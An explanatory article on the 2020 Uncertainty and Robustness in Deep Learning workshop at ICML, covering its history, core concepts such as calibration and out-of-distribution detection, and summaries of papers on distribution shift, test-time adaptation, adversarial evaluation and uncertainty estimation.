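# The Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning Workshop at ICML 2020

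## The workshop, its programme and the problems it addressed

The Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning workshop (UDL) was a one-day meeting on how neural networks behave when their inputs differ from their training data. It took place online on Friday 17 July 2020 as part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main annual conferences. The programme had five invited talks, a panel discussion and 140 accepted papers. The organisers were Yixuan "Sharon" Li, who joined the University of Wisconsin–Madison as an assistant professor around that time; Dan Hendrycks, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley; Jasper Snoek and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, research scientists at Google Brain; and Thomas Dietterich, a professor at Oregon State University.

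Lakshminarayanan, Tran and Snoek, two of whom were organisers, stated the workshop's motive in the summary of a lecture, *Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*. Deep learning models, they wrote, are "bad at signalling failure" because they tend to make their predictions with high confidence. This matters a great deal in a hospital or a car, since nobody has a reason to step in when a model is wrong but reports high confidence.

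UDL grew out of a workshop called "Uncertainty in Deep Learning", which Andrew Wilson, Lakshminarayanan, Dustin Tran and Matt Hoffman ran on 10 August 2018 at the Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence conference. Most of the nine topics listed by UAI (2018) were statistical methods for representing a model's uncertainty, and only one was robustness. In June 2019 the workshop moved to ICML, in Long Beach, California, and added "Robustness" to its name. The topics listed by ICML (2019) now included deliberate attacks on models and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. The 2020 meeting was therefore the second at ICML, and the third overall if the 2018 workshop is counted, as it is in Lakshminarayanan's biography for the lecture.

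One more edition followed on 23 July 2021, again online, with Silvia Chiappa and Sebastian Nowozin as additional organisers. The aims hardly changed, though Lakshminarayanan, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* of models "safely deployed in open environments", while the 2020 text described models that "reliably predict" in them. ICML's *Workshops* (2022) does not list UDL. Separate workshops now covered parts of its subject, and some of the same people helped organise them. Saurabh Garg and Zachary Lipton, who had a contributed talk at UDL 2020, co-organised "Principles of Distribution Shift"; Li co-organised a workshop on uncertainty estimates that need no assumptions about the data's distribution; and Matthias Hein, a UDL 2020 speaker, helped run one that collected new test sets for vision models.

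*Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* lists the 44 workshops that Neu and Paquette (2026) chose from 247 proposals, and UDL is not among them either. The most similar workshops on the list cover learning under "unknown unknowns" and uncertainty in AI agents. However, in its advice to people proposing workshops for 2026, ICML still gave "Uncertainty Representation under Distribution Shifts" as an example of a well-chosen subject, and "AI Safety" as an example of one too broad to stand out.

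### One classifier, several ways to fail

The organisers explained their subject with an example, reproduced in ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning Workshop (UDL)*. A neural network that has learned to classify handwritten digits may make a high-confidence prediction when shown a picture of a cat.

It helps to see how that can happen. A digit classifier typically ends in ten scores, $z_0$ to $z_9$, one per digit, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities:

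$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{z_j}}$$

The model's answer is the digit with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The ten probabilities always add up to one, so the network cannot output "none of these". It could still indicate uncertainty by giving each digit 10%, but it was trained only on digits, so nothing in training pushed it to do so for a cat. If one score happens to be six points above each of the other nine, the formula gives a confidence of about 98%.

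A model's training examples come from a population called its training distribution. *Practical Uncertainty Estimation & Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*, a 2020 tutorial by Tran, Snoek and Lakshminarayanan, states the usual assumption of machine learning as $p_{\text{test}}(y,x) = p_{\text{train}}(y,x)$, meaning that each combination of input $x$ and correct answer $y$ is as common in use as it was in training. Distribution shift is any case where these two distributions differ. The inputs may change while the correct answer for each stays the same, as when images of digits come from a new scanner. The mix of answers may also change, as when a post office starts serving a district whose postcodes contain many 9s.

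The digit classifier, which was trained on handwriting, might also be given a photograph of a house number. The photograph looks unlike the training data, but it still has a correct answer that a user wants the model to find. Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy in such conditions, and measuring it requires only a set of shifted examples with known answers.

A badly written 7 that could pass for a 1 raises a different issue. It belongs squarely to the training distribution, and even a careful person might get it wrong. What one can ask of the model is an honest estimate of its chances. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right:

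$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless at its task, for example if it answers "7" to every input with 10% confidence when all ten digits are equally common. Calibration also depends on the inputs, so a model can be calibrated on handwriting but not on house numbers.

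Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that do not come from the training distribution, so that the model can abstain or request help. If a digit classifier is given a picture of a cat, for example, no digit is right and the model should decline to answer. In practice, a detector scores how familiar each input is and flags those that fall below a threshold. The model's own confidence can serve as the score, but this fails if the model labels the cat as a digit with 98% confidence. Raising the threshold catches more cats but also rejects more legitimate digits.

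Anomaly detection is the wider task of flagging anything unusual, including events that can't be detected from any single input. For example, a thousand envelopes in a row with the same postcode might be worth a warning even if each one is easy to read.

Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has deliberately altered to make a model err. For example, an attacker changes a few pixels of a clear 7 so slightly that a person still reads 7, but the model classifies it as 1. Random smudges might almost never produce that exact pattern, so a high average score on smudged digits doesn't show that a model can withstand an attacker who searches for it.

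These problems all concern the same network, but they involve different questions: whether its answer is right, whether its confidence is justified, and whether it should answer at all. Solving one does not necessarily solve another, and two of them can conflict. A detector that flags every house number as unfamiliar succeeds by the definition above, but it also makes the classifier useless on inputs that the classifier might have read correctly. Whether a shift calls for a better answer or a refusal depends on whether a right answer exists and how harmful a mistake would be, and neither can be determined from the statistics of the inputs alone.

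The organisers wanted work on both. Lakshminarayanan (2020), in *Call for Papers*, named five areas:

- algorithms that detect changes in the data;
- ways to estimate and calibrate confidence;
- better accuracy on shifted data, with changes of time, place, hardware and image quality listed next to attacks;
- benchmark datasets and test protocols;
- applications such as self-driving vehicles and medical imaging.

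The 2019 workshop listed detection under robustness and had no separate item for benchmarks. By 2020 the organisers had separated detection from accuracy and made measuring them a research area of its own.

### Selection and format

Lakshminarayanan sent out the call on 29 March 2020 with a deadline of 22 May, and on 11 June announced an extension to 14 June, citing "the recent challenging situations". Authors could submit up to four pages, excluding references and appendices, and could leave their names on. The workshop would publish no proceedings, and *Call for Papers* (2020) allowed submissions that were under review elsewhere or had recently appeared in a conference or journal, provided the authors declared the overlap. Reviewers judged submissions on technical content, and decisions were due on 30 June.

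Acceptance under these rules shows only that reviewers looked at a short manuscript, probably knowing who wrote it, and thought its technical content worth presenting. It does not show that the work was new, or that anyone had checked long proofs and appendices with the care a journal would expect. Without the number of submissions, we cannot tell from the figure of 140 how selective the workshop was. Some papers, however, could have passed a much harder review before reaching a workshop. Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) listed their Oxford group's work for the week in *13 OATML Conference and Workshop papers at ICML 2020*, where a paper on self-driving cars appears under both the main conference and a workshop on autonomous driving. Five of the group's papers were at UDL. One of them, on learning to classify small photographs, appears to have changed its title between the group's list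 and the workshop's, from a sober description to "You won't believe you can learn CIFAR-10 with this". The workshop papers were working papers, so their standing has to be judged by what happened to them afterwards.

The workshop's move online changed how papers were presented. Six papers had ten-minute contributed talks and eight had five-minute spotlight talks. Authors recorded the talks in advance, and *Author Instructions* (2020) ruled out live questions. The other 126 papers had only a poster. All 140 papers had their own video calls during the same hour, which began at 9 a.m. Pacific time (1 a.m. in Seoul). The calls could continue into the coffee break. A visitor who spent five minutes at each poster could see twelve in the hour. For 2021 the organisers scheduled two live poster sessions, one at hours that suited Europe and Asia and one for the Americas.

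### The accepted papers

The 140 titles in ICML's *Poster Session* can be roughly sorted by keyword. Sixteen contain "Bayesian", which refers to methods that use a range of plausible models, weighted by how well each fits the data, instead of a single one. Thirteen contain "out-of-distribution" or its abbreviation, twelve contain "adversarial", and ten contain some form of "calibrate". Some titles contain more than one of these terms, and many contain none.

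Five of the 140 titles concern language, one each on hate speech detection, machine translation, multilingual question answering, text classification and attacks on language-processing models. Seven contain "image", "imaging" or "ImageNet", the name of a large collection of labelled photographs that the field used as a standard test. The gap between image and language work was almost certainly wider than these counts, because most titles name no kind of data and researchers on these problems commonly ran their experiments on photographs by default. Some titles indicate image data without using any of the three words, such as the one on CIFAR-10 (another photograph collection) and "Can Your AI Differentiate Cats from Covid-19?" The language count may also be too low, since a paper can test on text without saying so in its title, but a field working mainly on language would be unlikely to produce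 only five such titles in 140.

Judging again by titles, even fewer papers dealt with systems that take actions rather than assign labels. Four titles mention reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), Atari games or planning.

### The invited talks

Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen gave the opening invited talk, "Towards reliable and robust machine learning". He also co-authored three papers in the programme, which together cover much of what the talk's title suggests. One is about training models against attacks while controlling their confidence, another is about testing claimed defences, and the third is about seeking guarantees for OOD detection.

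Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard followed with the talk "Uncertainty in Deep Learning: How to be Bayesian?" Exact Bayesian calculation is infeasible for a large network, so researchers have to choose an approximation, and a poor choice can lead to confident predictions in regions where the model had no training data. Of the four accepted papers that Doshi-Velez co-wrote, the closest to the talk's topic is "BaCOUn", on Bayesian classifiers with uncertainty about out-of-distribution inputs.

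In the late morning Percy Liang of Stanford gave a talk, *Tradeoffs between Robustness and Accuracy* (recorded in Liang, 2020), on the concern that training a model to withstand altered inputs can lower its accuracy on ordinary ones. Better methods could remove this tradeoff if it comes from the training method or from too little data, but if it is unavoidable, anyone who deploys a model has to decide how much everyday performance to give up for protection. "A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness", an accepted paper by Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues, took up the same relationship. An hour-long panel discussion followed Liang's talk.

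Raquel Urtasun's talk, "Uncertainty and Robustness for Self-driving", covered the application that the organisers mentioned most often. Urtasun was then chief scientist of Uber's self-driving unit and a professor at the University of Toronto, and was also on the programme of ICML's autonomous driving workshop with a separate talk, *Neural Motion Planning for Self-Driving* (Urtasun, 2020).

The last invited speaker was Justin Gilmer of Google Brain, with "Why Adversarial Examples Feel Like Bugs". The title alludes to a 2019 dispute in which one side held that adversarial examples are not malfunctions. On this view, datasets contain patterns that predict the right answer well on ordinary data but that an attacker can flip with a tiny change, and a model that relies on them is fragile because it has learned something real about its data. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, published by the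 online journal Distill, the defenders of this view granted that a model need not learn such patterns just because the data contain them. They also pointed out that they could make models more robust by changing only the dataset, so the data must be partly responsible.

Gilmer had already answered them in "Adversarial Example Researchers Need to Expand What is Meant by 'Robustness'", a written comment with Hendrycks that is separate from the 2020 talk. The two also made the same point at the workshop in an accepted paper they co-wrote on how models perform under many kinds of distribution shift that involve no attacker.

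## Accuracy when test data differ from training data

Most research on robustness up to 2020 used altered photographs. Researchers added noise, blur or artificial fog to a standard test set and measured how much accuracy a classifier lost. Such a change is called a synthetic shift. A natural shift occurs in unmodified data, for example when photographs come from another country. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and control, but a deployed classifier mostly needs to cope with natural ones. Two papers accepted at UDL 2020 differed on whether methods that help with synthetic shifts also help with natural ones.

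### A test of 204 classifiers

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. Researchers had designed 86 of these to be robust, for instance by training them on distorted images, and had trained another 30 on far more data than the usual 1.2 million photographs. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a second test set whose makers tried to repeat ImageNet's original collection procedure; ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes; and sequences of video frames that a person would find nearly identical.

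It isn't enough to compare models' accuracy on shifted images, because a better classifier tends to do better on every test set. Suppose model A falls from 80% on the ordinary test to 75% on the shifted one, while model B falls from 90% to 76%. B is more accurate on both tests, but it loses 14 points and A loses only five. Taori and colleagues therefore measured how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts. They called this effective robustness:

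$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the ordinary test and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model whose ordinary accuracy is $x$. To estimate $\beta$, the researchers converted each accuracy $a$ of 78 models with no special robustness training to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, and fitted a straight line.

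For models A and B, suppose that $\beta(0.80) = 0.69$ and $\beta(0.90) = 0.80$. (Both baseline values are invented for this illustration.) Then

$$\rho(A) = 0.75 - 0.69 = +0.06, \qquad \rho(B) = 0.76 - 0.80 = -0.04.$$

On the shifted data, model A is six percentage points more accurate than its accuracy on unshifted data predicts, and model B is four points less accurate than predicted. B is still the better choice there because it gets one more image in a hundred right.

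For this reason Taori and colleagues also defined relative robustness, $\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$, which compares a model $f'$ that has had a robustness treatment with the same model $f$ without it. The two measures can have opposite signs. On one of the video tests, models trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but among versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, this training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points.

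Most methods designed for robustness improved robustness to the natural shifts little or not at all. Among models outside the standard group, effective robustness to image corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 ($r = 0.24$), and for robustness to attacks the correlation was about zero ($r = -0.05$). A model trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only one point of accuracy when tested on such images, while an ordinary model lost 12. But across video frames it lost 18 points, almost as many as the ordinary model's 19.

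Training on larger and more diverse data was the only treatment that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On ImageNetV2, a model trained on 11,000 categories instead of the usual 1,000 gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and several models trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. Training on 300 million Google images raised one model's effective robustness by 1.1 points and had no effect on another's.

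These comparisons do not show that the data caused the gains, because the models also differed in design and training method. When the researchers varied the training data, using as little as 1/32 of ImageNet or fewer categories, accuracy changed but effective robustness did not. They suggested that extra data might help only once a dataset is large, but left the question open.

### Paintings, storefronts and blurry photographs

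An early version of these results had been public since late 2019. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, replied to it a few weeks before the workshop. They listed seven hypotheses about robustness from earlier work, including the one they attributed to Taori's group, that synthetic methods do not help with natural shifts. To test the hypotheses they built three datasets:

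- ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. ImageNet's own annotators had instructions to leave such pictures out.
- StreetView StoreFronts has pictures of businesses from Google Street View. The training images came from the US, Canada and Mexico in 2019, and each test set changed the year, the camera or the country while keeping the other two fixed.
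- DeepFashion Remixed has photographs of clothes, with test sets that vary the size of the item, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom.

They also introduced DeepAugment, a way of producing varied training images. It takes a neural network that turns one image into another, such as one that sharpens low-resolution pictures, and damages it at random, for instance by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their sign. The damaged network then distorts each training photograph, but a person can still recognise the object, so the original label still applies. The classifier trains on these distorted pictures. DeepAugment can be used with AugMix, an older method that randomly combines simple operations such as moving the image or reducing its number of colours.

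The table gives error rates for ResNet-50 on the 200 categories, on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on ImageNet-R.

| Training | Ordinary error (%) | ImageNet-R error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| Ten times more labelled data | 7.0 | 62.8 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |
| Training against attacks | 25.1 | 68.6 |

The fairest comparisons are between models with similar error on ordinary photographs. Standard training and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix differ by only 0.1 points on those photographs but by 10.7 points on ImageNet-R, a difference too large for ordinary accuracy to explain. AugMix and the tenfold increase in data also have almost the same error on ordinary photographs, but AugMix's error is 3.9 points lower on ImageNet-R. Training against attacks gives the smallest gap between the two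 columns, but the highest error in both. Its high error on ordinary photographs is an example of the tradeoff that Percy Liang's talk addressed.

On the storefront images, by contrast, no method did much to close the gap between training and test conditions. The standard model misclassified 27.2% of new images taken under the training conditions, about 28% of images from other years or an older camera, and 56.7% of images from France. Error on the French images was 55.4% with AugMix and 59.1% with DeepAugment, so error roughly doubled whatever the method. The methods did little to close the gap on the clothing photographs either.

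Taori and colleagues then added DeepAugment and ImageNet-R to their own testbed. On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points for a ResNet-50 and 11.2 for a larger model. DeepAugment had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The two groups' measurements are therefore compatible. The ImageNet-R results refute the claim that synthetic methods never help with natural shifts, but Taori and colleagues had written only that there is "often little to no transfer", which fits the results on the French storefronts.

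Hendrycks and colleagues proposed an explanation for the pattern. ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture, such as the look of fur, and a line drawing of a cat keeps the shape but not the fur. DeepAugment changes textures and leaves shapes mostly intact, so it plausibly trains a model to use features that are still present in a drawing. French storefronts differ from American ones in architecture and design, and distorting photographs of American storefronts doesn't reproduce those differences.

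Improvements on artificial corruptions carried over to real photographs most directly for blur. On 1,000 naturally blurry photographs the group collected, DeepAugment with AugMix cut ResNet-50's error from 58.7% to 51.7%, and the methods that helped with artificial blur generally helped with real blur too. From this the group concluded that ImageNet-C, a benchmark of artificially corrupted photographs, is "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness". That conclusion is too broad, given their own storefront results. The evidence supports using artificial blur to predict performance on real blur, and perhaps using other artificial corruptions in the same way if they have a close natural counterpart.

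ImageNetV2 results may also deserve less weight. Classifiers score 11 to 14 points lower on it than on ImageNet, but Logan Engstrom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the drop shrinks to 3.6 points after correcting for statistical bias in how its makers chose the images. If they are right, the shift between the two datasets is small and leaves little for a robustness method to fix.

The same test set can also be shifted for one model and not for another, depending on their training data. A larger classifier, ResNeXt-101, had an ImageNet-R error of 57.5% with standard training and 47.9% with DeepAugment and AugMix. Pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures reduced the error to 24.2%. But Hendrycks and colleagues noted that artistic renditions are common on Instagram. Neither group knew how many of them were in the training pictures, so this model may simply have trained on the kind of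 picture in the test.

### Adapting to unlabelled test images

The methods described so far prepare a model before it is used on shifted data. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020), one of the workshop's contributed talks, proposed adjusting the model during use. A car in a sandstorm, for example, takes thousands of sandy pictures in a row. Even without labels, these pictures together contain information about how the inputs have changed.

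The method targets covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and correct answers does not. With $s$ for the source (training) distribution and $t$ for the target (test) distribution, the definition is:

$$p_s(y \mid x) = p_t(y \mid x), \qquad p_s(x) \neq p_t(x)$$

Many image classifiers contain layers that perform batch normalisation. Such a layer takes each internal feature of the network, subtracts the feature's mean $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so that later layers receive numbers in a familiar range. In normal use $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stay fixed at their values from training. Fog changes the typical values of the features, the fixed statistics no longer match, and later layers receive numbers outside the range they learned to handle. Schneider and colleagues re-estimated the statistics from $n$ test images and mixed them with the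 old ones:

$$\bar{\mu} = w\mu_s + (1-w)\mu_t, \qquad \bar{\sigma}^2 = w\sigma_s^2 + (1-w)\sigma_t^2, \qquad w = \frac{N}{N+n}$$

Here $w$ is the weight of the training statistics, and $N$ is the number of images they count as. With $N = 16$ and eight test images, the training statistics get two-thirds of the weight. A very large $N$ restores the unadapted model, and $N = 0$ discards the training statistics. The method does not change the network's learned weights.

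The researchers tested it on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five severities. The usual score, mean corruption error, divides the model's total error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older classifier, and averages the 15 ratios. Adaptation lowered ResNet-50's score from 76.7% to 62.2% and raised its plain accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. Even adapting to a single test image lowered the score to 71.4%, and adapting to eight lowered it to 65.0%. Adaptation also added to the gains from better training, lowering the score of a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix from 53.6% to 45.4%.

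However, the gain vanished for models pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. One such model's error barely changed, from 51.7% to 51.6%, and a larger model's error rose slightly, from 45.7% to 47.3%. This is likely because training on so many varied images already gives a model statistics that suit corrupted images.

Adaptation also depends on the test images all being changed in the same way. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions together, adaptation reduced ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. On natural shifts, the method reduced error on ImageNet-R by about four percentage points, helped slightly on ObjectNet and did not help on ImageNetV2.

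Nado, Padhy and colleagues at Google (2020), including workshop organisers Balaji Lakshminarayanan and Jasper Snoek, independently reached similar results in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*. They used only the test batch's statistics (the case $N = 0$ above) and reached a mean corruption error of 60.28% with a ResNet-50. Statistics saved from the first batch with a given corruption worked almost as well for later batches with that corruption.

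On ImageNetV2, this version lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%, because it replaced training statistics that still suited those images with a noisier estimate. It also did worse than the fixed statistics on a model pretrained on 300 million images. Test-time adaptation is therefore much better suited to a factory camera with a dirty lens, where one fault persists across many pictures, than to a website where each user uploads a photograph taken under different conditions.

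### Deliberate attack

An attacker looks for the most damaging change to an image within some limit, such as changing each colour value by no more than 8 steps out of 255. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack, so a weak attack makes the model seem more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that this had happened often. The most popular attack repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the model's error measure. It fails if the model's internal scores are so large that its confidence rounds to 100%, because the computed direction then becomes zero. Dividing all the scores by a constant makes the attack work again without changing the model's answers. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack uses an error measure that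 does not depend on the scale of the scores, adjusts its own step size, and adds two attacks of other kinds. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but two models, and for 13 it fell by more than 10%.

They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and it is still used that way. *VanillaBench* (2026) took its models from RobustBench, a public ranking that scores defences with AutoAttack. RobustBench's main tracks held 98 models for CIFAR-10 and 30 for ImageNet. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out that these entries differ in model design, training budget and use of synthetic data, so a higher rank may not reflect a better training method. Good results also hold only for the type and size of attack tested. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature, cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues with 16 models, nine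 attacks and 20 attack strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing.

### Consistency in current models

Effective robustness is hard to measure for the leading models of 2026. Measuring it requires an ordinary test set that matches the training data and a group of comparable models to set the baseline. Developers now train on enormous collections of web data and rarely disclose their contents, so outsiders often can't tell whether paintings or foggy roads are unfamiliar to a model. They can still check whether a model that answers a question correctly stays correct when the question changes slightly.

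*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they could answer the questions, but not reliably.

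Part of the fall would occur without any distribution shift, because a model that errs at random on 3% of answers will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. The questions are also unusually hard for models, because the researchers kept only seed questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed. ImageNet-A, one of the test sets used by Taori and colleagues, was filtered in a similar way and consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Among models better than ResNet-50, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Scores on Humanity's First Exam may rise just as quickly without a matching gain in everyday reliability.

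Visual perception, which dominated the 2020 workshop, accounted for 73% of the remaining errors. Extra reasoning at test time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

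## Calibrated confidence and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

Even the leading models of 2026 get some easy questions wrong, so it matters whether a model's confidence drops when it errs. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort $n$ answers into groups of similar confidence, and compare each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

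Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. Accuracy differs from confidence by 0.20 in the first group and by 0 in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is $0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.10$.

A useless model can have an ECE of zero, for example if it always outputs 50% when two classes are equally common. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) therefore preferred measures that reach their best value only when a model outputs the true probabilities. One such measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not). The 50% model scores 0.25. A model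 that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time also has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is much better, at $0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$.

### Lower confidence far from the training data

An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundaries between classes. A network trained to recognize digits may confidently label a picture of a cat as a 7 because the picture lies deep in the region it assigns to 7, even though no training image is nearby. A common remedy is an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks and is less confident where they disagree. But ten networks need about ten times the computation of one.

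Liu and colleagues wanted a similar effect from a single network. They first worked out what a model should output if it has no information about inputs outside its training distribution, and if the right answers there may be as unfavourable as possible. With $K$ classes and a probability $q$ that the input is familiar, the best output in the worst case is

$$p(y \mid x) = q\,p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) + (1-q)\,\frac{1}{K}$$

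If a digit classifier gives 98% to 7 and the input has an even chance of being familiar, the confidence should be $0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.54$. But an ordinary network provides no estimate of $q$. The group's method, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), uses distance from the training data instead. It has two components.

The first replaces the network's last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the network's internal representations of two inputs, their similarity is $\exp(-\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2/2)$, which is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. The variance of the class scores rises when an input is far from all training examples. In the experiments, SNGP drew ten sets of scores with that variance, turned each into probabilities and averaged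 them. When the variance is high, the ten sets differ widely and the average moves towards equal probabilities. An exact Gaussian process would be too slow on a large dataset, so SNGP approximates it with 1,024 random features.

These distances mean little if the earlier layers have already mapped the cat and a 7 to the same place. The second component, spectral normalisation, is meant to prevent this. Many networks consist of layers of the form $x + g(x)$, and spectral normalisation limits how much $g$ can stretch the difference between two inputs. If the limit is a factor $\alpha < 1$, then after $m$ layers

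$$(1-\alpha)^m\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2)\rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^m\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert$$

This guarantees little for a deep network, because with $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten layers, distances could still shrink by a factor of about a thousand. The main evidence for SNGP is therefore its results. The table shows its results on ordinary and corrupted CIFAR-10 test images.

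| Method | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | ECE, ordinary | ECE, corrupted | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 72.9 | 0.023 | 0.153 | 3.9 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 72.5 | 0.025 | 0.178 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian process only | 71.7 | 0.029 | 0.175 | 5.6 |
| SNGP (both) | 74.6 | 0.018 | 0.090 | 6.3 |
| Ensemble of ten | 77.9 | 0.010 | 0.087 | 38.1 |

Corruption made the ordinary network's expected calibration error (ECE) almost seven times as large. Neither component reduced ECE by itself, but the two together brought it close to the ensemble's in a sixth of the time. The ensemble was still more accurate.

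A classification can be uncertain because the input is far from the training data or because it is close to the boundary between classes. A badly written 7, for example, is close to many training examples but also close to the boundary with 1. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a follow-up on SNGP, therefore treats the two distances as equally important.

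A later paper, *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022), reported less favourable results for the wider family of methods that run one network once. Most of these methods output an uncertainty score that isn't a probability, so ECE does not apply. Postels, Segu and colleagues instead measured the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this was 0.78 for an ordinary network, 0.83 for SNGP, 0.85 for an ensemble and 0.87 for Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. The five other single-run methods scored between 0.67 and 0.79, so the best of them barely improved on the ordinary network.

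The researchers also tested simulated driving scenes in which the light faded and rain increased. SNGP scored 0.853 on these scenes and the ordinary network's own uncertainty scored 0.854, although the researchers wrote that SNGP was consistently better. A method called DDU, which scores how typical an input's internal representation is, fell to 0.467, worse than guessing. This is probably because a representation contains much that has no bearing on whether the answer is right. For example, a dusk sky may be unusual for the model even though the car beneath it is easy to recognise.

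### Averaging when every model is wrong

Ensembles did well in both comparisons. One of the workshop's contributed talks, *Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019), gave a theoretical reason to combine models that differ and an objection to the standard Bayesian way of combining them. Finale Doshi-Velez's invited talk concerned how to choose an approximation to Bayesian calculation. Masegosa argued that even the exact calculation gives suboptimal predictions if training and test examples come independently from the same distribution and no model in the family matches that distribution exactly. The second condition holds for almost any practical model.

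For example, suppose a coin is fair, but the family contains only two models, one that gives heads a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.1. Averaging them equally gives the correct probability, 0.5. But after 505 heads and 495 tails, the first model fits the data better, and its Bayesian weight is $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, times the second's. The Bayesian prediction is therefore almost exactly 0.9, and more tosses will usually make the imbalance worse.

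Masegosa's general argument compares two quantities. Let $L(\theta)$ be the expected log loss of a single model $\theta$, where log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Let $\rho$ be a set of weights on the models, and $CE(\rho)$ the expected log loss of their weighted average prediction. Then

$$CE(\rho) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[L(\theta)]$$

With enough data, the Bayesian weights minimise the right-hand side and concentrate on the best single model, but predictive performance depends on the left-hand side. In the coin example, the right-hand side is 1.20 for any weights, while the left-hand side falls to 0.69 when the weights are equal. The two sides have the same minimum only if no average predicts better than the best single model, as when one model in the family is exactly right.

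Masegosa then proved a tighter bound, $CE(\rho) \le \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[L(\theta)] - \mathbb{V}(\rho)$, where $\mathbb{V}(\rho)$ measures how much the models' predictions vary. This means the members of an ensemble should each fit the data well and differ from one another. Training on the average loss alone can produce several copies of one model, which predict no better than one copy. In an experiment, Masegosa started all members of an ensemble from the same parameter values and trained them on the same batches, so that only the variance term could make them diverge. These ensembles predicted better than single models.

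The networks in these experiments had only 20 hidden units, so the size of the gain may not carry over to large networks. The theorem's first premise also excludes distribution shift, so the theorem does not explain why ensembles stayed relatively well calibrated on corrupted images.

### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

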